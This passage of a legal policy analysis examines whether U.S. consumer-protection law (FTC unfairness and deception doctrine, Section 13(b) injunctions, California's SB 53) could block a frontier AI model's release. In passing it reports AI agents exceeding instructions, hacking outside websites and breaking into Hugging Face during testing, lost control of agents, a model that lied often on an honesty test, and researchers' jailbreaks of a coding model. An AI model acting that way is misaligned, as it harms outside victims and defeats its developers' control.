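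The order is even less relevant to a model that causes harm without anyone misusing it. Ferguson's examples, pencils and printers, do nothing until someone uses them. Holyoak likewise stressed that the FTC had not alleged that "the neutral service itself is a source of harm." The Associated Press reported that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had disclosed cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions and hacking outside websites. In such cases, the FTC would not need to prove what a customer intended and could apply the unfairness test to the developer's own conduct.

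However, Ferguson's objections may extend beyond misuse. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Justice Department, citing "risks and harms to young users" (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). Ferguson wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. His First Amendment objection would be weaker in a case about an agent that breaks into computers. His reading of Section 5 is harder to assess, because the complaint was not public and he withheld his detailed reasons.

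## Does a risk of harm count before anyone is harmed?

An unreleased model has not injured any customers, so an official who wants to stop it under the unfairness test has to show that its release "is likely to cause" substantial injury. Congress did not define "likely," and the FTC and the courts have disagreed about what it means. If it means "probable," the law covers everyday harms such as scams but probably not a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance. If a harm's severity can make up for its low probability, the law could cover both.

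### The 1980 policy statement

The FTC's original three-part test did not contain the word "likely." In its 1980 statement, the FTC ruled out speculative harms but added in a footnote that an injury could be substantial if it raised "a significant risk of concrete harm." Philip Morris created such a risk by giving away razor blades, since the possible injuries and victims were easy to identify.

The footnote explains when an injury is substantial. But when Congress wrote the test into law in 1994, it used "likely" to describe the connection between a company's conduct and the injury. If exposing people to a serious risk is already an injury, a developer causes that injury on the day it releases a dangerous model. Otherwise, an official has to show that the harm itself is likely to follow.

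The FTC also said that it might not be the right agency to act on a health or safety problem if another agency had primary responsibility for it. It had turned down a petition about aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying them. No federal agency has primary responsibility for the safety of frontier models in general. But if a model had gone through a federal safety review, its developer could argue that the FTC should defer to the reviewers.

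### International Harvester's tractors

The FTC considered a rare but severe danger in a 1984 case against International Harvester, which made farm tractors. The fuel tank on its gasoline tractors was close to the engine, so the fuel could get hot enough to boil. If the driver then loosened the cap, gasoline could shoot out and catch fire. In one company test, the jet reached twenty feet. Harvester knew about the problem for seventeen years before it warned customers directly, according to *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984).

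Harvester had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors since 1939, and the FTC knew of twelve serious accidents that had injured people, one of them fatally. Those accidents involved less than 0.001 percent of the tractors over more than forty years. The FTC decided that the risk was too low to make the tractors unfit for normal use, so Harvester had not deceived anyone by staying silent. But it found the silence unfair, because the burns were severe, farmers did not know about the danger, and a warning would have cost little in comparison.

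A low accident rate therefore doesn't rule out an unfairness case. However, Harvester's customers had already suffered burns, so the FTC did not have to predict harm. It noted that most unfairness cases involve past harm, although it could also bring one over a likely injury.

A footnote in the decision is more useful for a new model. One commissioner had objected to the use of accident rates, and the majority replied that they were the best measure of risk for a product with a long history. Without one, the FTC would rely on the best indirect evidence it could find. For a model nobody has used, that would mostly be test results.

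The case is less helpful to someone who wants to keep a product off the market. The FTC's lawyers asked only for an order about warnings, and the commissioners issued no order at all. By then, Harvester had written to 630,000 customers and stopped making gasoline tractors. The commissioners also rejected a broader order covering safety hazards on all of Harvester's farm equipment, because they could not see how to define "safety hazard" without listing every possible cause of an accident.

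### Wyndham and D-Link

The FTC alleged that hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, obtained payment card details for more than 619,000 customers, and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. In 2015 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if a criminal is the more direct cause. It also pointed out that, under the law, a practice can be unfair before any injury occurs.

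The court's comment about future injury did not affect the outcome, because the fraud had already happened. The court was also deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. Still, it described unfairness as weighing costs and benefits, including the probability and expected size of the harm.

After the first break-in, Wyndham could hardly call the second and third unforeseeable. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be releasing a new model with the same weak safeguards that criminals had already defeated in an earlier one.

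The FTC did worse in 2017 against D-Link, which makes internet routers and cameras. It alleged that D-Link had left its devices open to well-known attacks, but it did not identify any customer whose information had been stolen. A federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness charge because he thought the FTC had described an injury that was possible but not likely. He let some deception charges continue. He also suggested that the FTC would have had a better argument if it had based the injury on what customers paid for devices that were less secure than D-Link claimed.

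D-Link doesn't bind other judges, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the district where it was decided. The ruling suggests that a list of a model's weaknesses may not be enough without evidence that someone is likely to exploit them. An unreleased model would be an even harder case, because D-Link's products were already in people's homes.

### LabMD

The most direct dispute about "likely" involved LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. Its billing manager installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on her work computer and accidentally shared a file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 people. A data-security company called Tiversa found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, helped get the file to the FTC. There was no evidence that an identity thief ever saw it.

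An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's case, reasoning that a hypothetical risk did not make injury likely. The commissioners reversed the decision 3–0 in July 2016. They ruled that revealing medical information was an injury in itself, and that the exposure was also likely to cause further harm, such as medical identity theft. They interpreted "likely to cause" as creating a significant risk, so a large enough potential injury could qualify even if its probability was low. They did not strictly need this interpretation, since the FTC said it had found both the probability and the size of the harm to be high.

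LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), three judges put the FTC's order on hold. They accepted that "likely" might mean "probable" or "reasonably expected," but either meaning required more than the FTC had demanded. They did not think the word could cover "something that has a low likelihood."

This makes it harder to stop a model over a small chance of catastrophe, but the ruling was only preliminary. LabMD had closed and had less than $5,000 in cash, and because a delay would hurt nobody, it needed only to raise a serious legal question. Still, the judges doubted the FTC's interpretation even though they then had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, so the FTC would now find it harder to defend the same interpretation.

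The final ruling in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* left the question open. Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly, but struck down the FTC's order because it told the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program without naming any specific act it had to stop. Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that the program lacked a particular measure. Each side would bring an expert, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. If the judge required that measure, and later another, the court would end up managing the company.

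An order telling an AI developer to adopt "reasonable safeguards" would have the same problem. This weakens LawAI's plan to spread safety practices one case at a time, at least when a developer refuses to settle. An order not to release a particular model is much clearer, but the FTC would have to say when the ban ends. A ban that lasts "until the model is safe" is as vague as "reasonably designed." The developer and the judge could check a more specific condition, such as "until outside testers confirm that the model cannot complete these five cyberattacks."

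Tjoflat also wrote that substantial injury isn't enough by itself, and that a practice must be unfair under a standard already established in a statute, the Constitution or the common law (law made by judges). This is a questionable reading of the 1980 policy statement he relied on, because the FTC said there that consumer injury could be sufficient on its own. He thought the FTC's standard in LabMD came from negligence law.

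If other courts follow him, an official would need to find such a standard for AI. Negligence law might cover a careless release, but it usually compensates people for harm they have already suffered. The frontier-AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois might be more useful if a developer had broken one. But the FTC said in 1980 that a policy it relied on heavily should be widely shared, and laws in three states may not be enough to show that.

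### A small chance of disaster

Two hypothetical models illustrate the disagreement about "likely." Model A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs consumers $9.5 billion. Model B has a 95 percent chance of enabling scams that cost consumers $10 million. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $9.5 million for both.

| | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | If "likely" means probable | If severity can make up for low probability |
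|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | $9.5 billion | $9.5 million | Not likely | Can count as likely |
| Model B | 95% | $10 million | $9.5 million | Likely | Can count as likely |

A judge who thinks "likely" means "probable" would dismiss the case against Model A and allow the one against Model B. A judge who multiplies probability by severity would treat the two alike. If the cyberattack would instead cost $95 billion, Model A's expected loss would be ten times Model B's, but the first judge would still dismiss the case against Model A.

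Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity makes more sense as a way to manage risk, and it has some support in negligence law. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. If Tjoflat is right that the FTC borrowed its standard from negligence, the agency could argue that it should use this method too.

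Multiplying probability by severity fits poorly with the word Congress chose, "likely," which few people would use for a 1-in-1,000 chance. It also gives officials too much freedom, because a one-in-a-million chance of a $9.5 trillion disaster has the same expected loss as Model A, and nobody can measure a probability that small for a new technology. The FTC's phrase "significant risk" may be a reasonable compromise if it means that severity can lower the required probability, but not to almost nothing.

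The result also depends on whether a court considers the risk to one user or to all users together. The chance that a particular Harvester tractor would burn someone was less than 1 in 100,000, but with 1.3 million tractors in use, some people were almost certain to be burned. Similarly, if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every ten million conversations, it will do so about 100 times in a billion conversations. A judge who requires a probable injury could still find injury likely in that case. That requirement is most likely to exclude a single, improbable catastrophe.

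### Whether the victims could have avoided it

People need to understand why a precaution matters, which weakens a developer's argument that users can avoid harm by following its instructions. Harvester made this argument because it had told farmers in its newer manuals not to remove the cap from a hot or running tractor. The FTC rejected it because the manuals did not explain that burning gasoline might shoot out. One farmer testified that he had taken caps off "many, many" times without trouble. Similarly, an office manager given only a general warning that an AI agent "may make mistakes" would probably not realize that it might break into another company's computers.

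Bystanders have even less chance to protect themselves. A hospital can install security updates, but those won't protect it if the model finds a flaw nobody knew about.

A developer could argue that injury to bystanders is a matter for criminal law or a safety regulator. The FTC said in 1980 that most of its unfairness cases involve sellers who interfere with consumers' ability to make their own choices, and it added in the Harvester decision that it does not ordinarily try to bring about particular social outcomes. A bystander harmed by a cyberattack made no choice that the developer could have interfered with. However, the text of the statute doesn't require interference with a purchase, and Wyndham shows that a company can be responsible for what criminals do to people it failed to protect.

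### Who counts as a consumer

The injury also has to be to "consumers," an odd word for the victims of a cyberattack. The FTC has not limited the term to people who buy things for their homes. It counted the farmers who drove Harvester's tractors for work. In LabMD, it counted patients whose doctors had sent their samples to the laboratory, and who may not have chosen LabMD or even heard of it.

These cases would help the FTC if a model were used to attack a hospital. Patients whose records were stolen or whose operations were delayed would be consumers in much the same sense as LabMD's patients. The hospital's own repair costs are less certain to count as harm to a consumer. If the hospital was paying for the model, it would be a customer like the farmer who bought a dangerous tractor, though a large institution might get less sympathy than a person with burns.

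But the farmers used Harvester's product, and LabMD held the patients' information. A hospital that never dealt with the developer has no such connection to it, and neither do people who lose electricity after an attack on a power company. The FTC would probably base the case on individuals who lost money or medical care, and argue that everyone is a consumer of electricity and hospital services.

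The word "consumers" would be hardest to apply to an attack on a military base or the release of a biological weapon. A judge might doubt that Congress meant a law about business practices to cover biological weapons, even though the victims of a pandemic are consumers in the sense that everybody is and their injury is obviously substantial.

### What a model's benefits are worth

A practice that is likely to injure consumers is still not unfair if its benefits outweigh the injury. Which benefits count depends on which practice the official calls unfair. In the Harvester case the practice was the failure to warn, so the FTC compared the burns with the cost of warning people, about $2.8 million for the campaign the company eventually ran, and did not have to consider how useful tractors are. EPIC's argument about OpenAI's missing precautions works the same way.

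A ban on release is different because it takes the whole model away from users for as long as it lasts. Suppose ten million people would each get $20 a month more value from Model A than from existing models. Delaying it for a month would cost them $200 million, far more than the model's expected loss of $9.5 million. Even if the delay removed the risk completely, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the cyberattack were above about 2 percent, and in this example it is 0.1 percent.

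An official could respond that the developer should add a cheaper safeguard instead of delaying the model. The case for requiring such a safeguard is strong if one exists; otherwise, the official has to justify the cost of the delay. The FTC said in 1984 that it gives consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases about physical safety, but Model A would not be a close case on these numbers.

The comparison also depends on whether a rival already sells a similar model. If one does, blocking the new model takes little away from users, but it also does little to stop criminals, who can use the rival's model. A ban does the most good when the new model can do something dangerous that existing ones can't, which is often also when legitimate users have the most to gain from it.

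### Internal training

Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce," a limit that is unlikely to protect a developer that is still training a model. Congress added "or affecting" in 1975, and the FTC took this to mean that Congress wanted the law to reach as far as its constitutional power over interstate commerce. A frontier developer buys enormous amounts of chips and electricity to make a product it plans to sell nationwide. Internal conduct can also count as a practice, since the data-security cases were about how companies ran their own computers.

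Injury is the bigger obstacle. Training a model does not injure consumers just because the finished model might. The developer could still add safeguards, limit access or decide not to release the model. An official who intervened during training would have to predict those decisions as well as the effects of a release.

The case is stronger when the danger comes from the internal work itself. Thieves could steal a poorly protected model before it is released. Agents could also harm outsiders during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official could then argue that weak security or poor containment is already likely to injure people. But the natural remedy would be to fix the security or stop the tests, not to ban training in general.

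### Evidence an official would need

Much of the evidence against Harvester came from its own records, which showed when engineers began testing the problem, what they found, and how many accidents the company knew about. An AI developer's test results would be the obvious equivalent, and the FTC can demand them before it brings a case.

However, a test usually shows what a model can do and not what people will do with it. The FTC made a similar point when it canceled its order against Rytr, since the FTC found that the possibility of misuse did not make injury likely. To stop a model that is good at cyberattacks, an official would probably need evidence on several points:

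- The model can carry out the attack under realistic conditions, including against a network with active defenders.
- Attackers could get access to it and defeat its safeguards.
- It would let them do something they could not already do with existing tools.
- The attack would seriously injure consumers, and not only embarrass a company.
- A delay or an added safeguard would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost.

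The developer's tests could answer the first question and part of the second. Records of how people misused an earlier model would help with the rest, especially if the new model had similar safeguards and was more capable. Outside experts could estimate how many attackers would try and how much damage they would do.

A court might not accept those estimates. In LabMD, the administrative law judge and the commissioners disagreed about whether the exposure of the same file was likely to hurt anyone. The appeals judges who put the order on hold found it improbable that someone had downloaded the file years earlier and was still waiting to misuse it. Officials trying to block a new model wouldn't have to overcome years of harmless use, but they would also have no victims to point to.

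The strongest evidence would probably be a developer's own prediction. If its staff wrote that they expected criminals to defeat the safeguards within weeks of release, and executives decided to launch anyway, a judge could find injury likely without accepting the FTC's broader reading of "likely." A memo putting the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would show that the company knew about the risk, but the judge would still have to decide whether "likely" covers odds that low.

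## Can false safety claims be grounds for stopping a model?

An official who bases a case on a false safety claim does not have to predict a disaster, because deception requires no separate proof of injury. The claim can break the law even before the developer has finished training the model. But the company can usually correct the claim and launch the same model.

### How safety documents become enforceable

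Frontier developers publish a lot about safety, but little of it looks like advertising apart from their marketing pages. A safety framework describes which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card reports a particular model's test results and safeguards. Usage policies list prohibited uses of the model, and marketing pages describe how carefully the company built it.

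The FTC has enforced privacy policies for more than twenty years, even though they don't look like advertising. In 2002 it settled a case with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised privacy to people who signed up for reminders to take their medicine. An employee then sent hundreds of subscribers an email that showed all their addresses. Lilly hadn't meant to break its promise, but the FTC argued that the promise implied reasonable precautions and that Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee. By the same reasoning, a developer that says it tests dangerous models in a secure environment may be implying that it has checked whether the environment is secure.

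A company can also face a much larger penalty if it violates an order that settled earlier deception claims. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC allegations that it had told users they could keep information private and then made some of it public. The FTC later accused the company of violating the resulting order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

A true statement can mislead if it leaves out too much. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

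The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, even in documents that almost nobody reads, such as privacy policies. That weakens the objection that almost nobody reads a developer's safety framework. A developer could argue more persuasively that promises protecting only outsiders don't matter to its customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may not care whether the company's research models can escape from a test environment, because the likely victim is a stranger. The FTC might have to show that such a promise affects customers' choices, which would be easier if the company uses its reputation for safety to win business.

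### A reasonable basis for the claim

The FTC does not always have to prove that a claim is false. Under the substantiation doctrine, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The doctrine comes from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that Pfizer needed support before claiming that the product would anesthetize nerves in sunburned skin. A law review comment, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, quotes the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim is illegal "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true."

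The FTC later connected this rule to deception. In 1974 it held that making an objective claim without a reasonable basis was deceptive, and in 1977 it said that a company making a product claim also represents that it has such a basis (Arnold & Porter, 2011). A developer that calls its model safe is therefore also claiming to have a reasonable basis for saying so.

How good the grounds must be depends on six factors, which the FTC listed in a 1984 policy statement:

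- the type of claim;
- the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of developing evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the company must already have the tests. Evidence it collects later does not excuse the company, although the FTC may drop a case if the claim turns out to be true. Approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect the company either.

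Suppose a developer announces that a new model is "tested and safe to deploy." The "tested" claim is fairly easy to enforce. The developer must have run the tests before the announcement, on a model similar enough to the one it is releasing.

Google faced questions about its safety evaluations in February 2026 after updating its Deep Think mode, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the Gemini 3 Pro model. When the group asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the earlier model's evaluations applied. Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was "safe to launch." The FTC could demand those evaluations and check their dates.

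It is harder to decide what evidence a company needs to call a model "safe". A false claim could have very serious consequences, which is a reason to demand strong evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expected the evidence for AI performance claims to include information about training and testing, and noted that the standards were still developing. Many developers could support the claim if "safe" means only that the model passed the company's tests, but perhaps none could if it means that the model is unlikely to contribute to any serious harm.

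OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a coding model released in February, shows how an argument over evidence might go. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards), partly because they would be hard to find. But the card also reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. Other testers, working with earlier versions, found six complete ones in 1,375 hours. An official could argue that these results undercut the claim. OpenAI could answer that it also relied on monitoring accounts and fixing problems quickly, and that it had published the results.

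### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC's case against Workado is a simpler example. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was right only 53 percent of the time on general-purpose text. Workado had also claimed to use a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only for academic writing.

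The FTC's commissioners approved the complaint and settlement 3–0 in April 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, and made the order final that August. Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detector works, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC for several years.

The order does not require Workado to improve the detector or stop selling it. Workado could legally sell a tool that is right 53 percent of the time, as long as it doesn't suggest the tool is more accurate than that.

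The case was also easy to prove because Workado had advertised a number. In much the same way, the FTC can check a developer's claim that its filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, but most safety claims are less precise.

### SB 53 and the supply of safety claims

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they are complying. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, which Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

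A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. It must also regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

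*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

Under SB 53, developers publish dated, fairly specific statements that an official bringing a deception case can compare with what the company did. A developer that breaks its published framework might also violate the unlawful and fraudulent prongs of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). A UCL injunction could matter more than SB 53's $1 million fine, which is small for a large AI developer.

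The companies still decide what to promise. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a short Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed commitments in a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI also has two documents, a Frontier Governance Framework for the new law and an older Preparedness Framework. Deception law is useful because it covers voluntary promises too. If a company publishes its strongest commitments outside the document that SB 53 makes binding, it can still mislead people by breaking them.

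### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk under the framework. The group said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

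OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for it and had relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

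Ambiguity is a weak defense to a deception charge. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, if reasonable people could understand a claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the company is responsible for the false one. OpenAI's intent would matter less than how its readers reasonably understood the claim.

OpenAI's better defense is that it explained its interpretation when it released the model. But the system card's introduction says that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards," and Gallagher notes that the explanation appears on page 29. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy says a disclosure must be prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression. An explanation on page 29 might not meet that standard, at least for readers who stopped at the introduction.

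No SB 53 case over the release has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework said the company would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project could find no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

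California sued OpenAI in November, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, but its title page cites the UCL and the state's nuisance law, not SB 53. The watchdog's separate complaint had not stopped OpenAI from releasing more capable models.

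### Correcting the claim and launching anyway

Even if an official proved that a developer had broken its framework, the developer could offer to change the framework. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A company that announces such a change before acting on it has probably not deceived anyone about its future models.

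Courts have also favored correction when it would solve the problem. In a 1946 case, the FTC had ordered a company to stop calling its coats "Alpacuna" because the name suggested they contained vicuña wool. The Supreme Court told the FTC to consider whether adding a few words of explanation would be enough. Banning a frontier model is a more drastic remedy than banning a coat's name, so a judge is unlikely to do it because of a misleading paragraph in the model's system card.

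There is an exception for people who have already relied on a promise. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its privacy policy and rented the information out. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to data collected under the old one. This exception helps existing customers, but it would not usually stop a new model unless the developer had trained it on data that customers provided under the earlier promise.

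Correcting a false safety claim can still hurt a developer. It might have to tell customers, shortly before a launch, that it had not run the tests it promised or that the model had failed them. Some companies would rather delay the launch and run the tests. The admission could also help an official bring an unfairness case, since the developer could not easily say afterward that it didn't know about the risk.

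The best case for an order against a launch would involve a promise about the launch itself. In August 2025 xAI published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The promise was specific and easy to check, and the company could have kept it by not releasing the model.

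But xAI could also have made its statements accurate by withdrawing the limit. The FTC could ask for an order requiring a company to keep its promise, but it would have to explain why a prominent correction would not be enough.

According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*, OpenAI pledged in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Because this promise covers training, it is one of the few ways that consumer protection law might affect that stage. However, OpenAI decides what those standards should be, so it has considerable control over when the pause ends.

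### Vague promises and the cost of candor

Developers can avoid much of this by promising less. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is probably puffery, because nobody can test it and few people would rely on it. Even a detailed promise can be vague in practice. To meet one part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model must find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels." After the Hugging Face attack, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the threshold but acknowledged that this phrase left room for dispute.

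Legal liability would give companies another reason to write this way, or to interpret their test results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But it came from a policy the company could change, and it would probably be stronger if each threshold could lead to a lawsuit.

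Opponents can also use a company's honest warnings against it, as CAIDP did with OpenAI's system card in 2023. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups use these warnings to argue that the companies know how dangerous their products are, and don't claim that the warnings are false.

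A developer that exaggerates how safe its model is risks a deception case, but admitting the danger gives its opponents evidence for an unfairness case. If developers respond by publishing as little as SB 53 permits, outsiders will lose one of their main sources of information about frontier models. Officials could reduce this problem by suing over statements that were false when the company made them, and by treating developers more leniently if they promptly disclose a broken commitment.

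### When a deception order restricts the product

Some deception orders ban a company from a line of business. DiResta describes two involving AI. FBA Machine told customers they would earn substantial income from online stores that used AI-powered software, and the FTC alleged that it defrauded them of more than $15 million. The proposed settlement would permanently ban the company and its owner from selling business opportunities. The FTC accused Air AI of making similar promises to entrepreneurs and small businesses, and the proposed order would also ban that company from selling business opportunities.

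In both cases, customers had little reason to pay for the opportunity without the false claims about income. A frontier model, by contrast, can still write code or summarize documents after its developer deletes every safety claim from its website.

An order against a safety claim is more likely to stop sales of a particular version of a model when safety is the main reason to buy that version. If a developer sold a chatbot as safe for young children to use alone but had no evidence for this, an order against the claim could end that product, because few parents would buy it without the assurance. The developer could still sell the same model to adults.

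A deception order could have a wider effect combined with SB 53. Suppose the FTC ordered a developer not to make safety claims without reliable evidence. The developer could avoid making any when it launched its next model, but California would still require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. If the summary said the risk was low and the developer lacked reliable evidence, it could face daily fines for violating the FTC's order. This comes close to requiring tests before a launch. But the developer could also truthfully write that the risk was high, or that it did not know the risk, and release the model anyway.

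## How quickly could a court halt a launch?

AI developers often announce a model on the day they release it, so three weeks' warning would be more than an official could usually expect. An FTC administrative case is too slow to help, because the company can keep selling until it loses. An official would need a judge to block the release while the case is pending. The judge could issue a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that usually lasts about two weeks, or a preliminary injunction, which can last as long as the case does.

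Judges have sometimes issued restraining orders on the day the FTC asked for them, mostly against small companies that were taking people's money under false pretenses. A dispute over a frontier model would probably resemble a large merger case, in which both sides bring experts and even a rushed decision takes about a month.

### Section 13(b) and an announced release date

Congress added Section 13(b) to the FTC Act in 1973 because unfair practices could continue for years while the agency finished a case. The section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 53*, lets the FTC ask a federal court for an order when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces. The FTC does not have to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the order proves mistaken. If it wins an order before starting its own administrative case, it must start one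 within a period the judge sets, at most twenty days.

The Third Circuit read "about to violate" strictly in *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma, Inc.* (2019). Shire made an expensive antibiotic, and the FTC alleged that it sent regulators 43 mostly meritless filings to delay cheaper generic versions. The filings stopped in 2012. The FTC sued in 2017, arguing that Shire had the motive and the opportunity to do the same thing with another drug. The court upheld the dismissal of the case because Section 13(b) requires a violation that is happening or impending, and a suspicion that a past offender will offend again isn't enough. It didn't decide how close a future violation has to be.

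Unlike Shire, a developer that has announced a release date has given the FTC about the best evidence it could get that an act is imminent, so the dispute would be over whether the release is illegal. *Shire* is a bigger obstacle during training, when there may be no release date and the developer may never release the model. Section 13(b) is therefore most useful between the announcement and the release, which may be only days apart.

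Courts elsewhere have used looser language. Halm (2022) contrasts *Shire* with a 1985 decision that allowed injunctions against wrongs that are "ongoing or likely to recur." That decision came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. But the Third Circuit pointed out that the 1985 judges had not interpreted the words "about to violate."

A company can also avoid an order by stopping the conduct at issue. Kramer Levin's *Louisiana Court Denies FTC's Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* describes a case against Traffic Jam Events, which had mailed deceptive advertisements that seemed to offer COVID-19 relief money. The company had stopped the mailings and said it would not repeat them, so the judge found no current or imminent violation. A developer could similarly postpone its launch. This would give the official a temporary halt, but the developer could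 set a new date later, and the FTC would have to be ready to return to court.

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Section 13(b) lets the FTC seek injunctions but not refunds. The case concerned a $1.27 billion order against Scott Tucker, whose payday-loan companies misled borrowers. The loss of refunds hardly matters to someone trying to stop a launch, and the opinion may even help, because it describes the provision's purpose as stopping "seemingly unfair practices" while the FTC determines whether they are lawful.

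### How strong the FTC's case has to be

Someone who wants a preliminary injunction must normally show that they will probably win, that they will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. Under the simpler test in Section 13(b), the judge weighs the equities, meaning the hardships and public interests on each side, and considers the FTC's "likelihood of ultimate success."

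Under the test in the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), the FTC does not have to show irreparable harm. It can meet the likelihood-of-success requirement by raising questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserve a thorough investigation.

The choice of test could decide the first case about a frontier model, because the FTC's legal theory would be new. A judge who is unsure whether "likely to cause" covers a small chance of a catastrophe would find it hard to say that the FTC will probably win, as the ordinary test requires. But the same judge could easily call the question difficult and doubtful, which would help the FTC under the Ninth Circuit's test.

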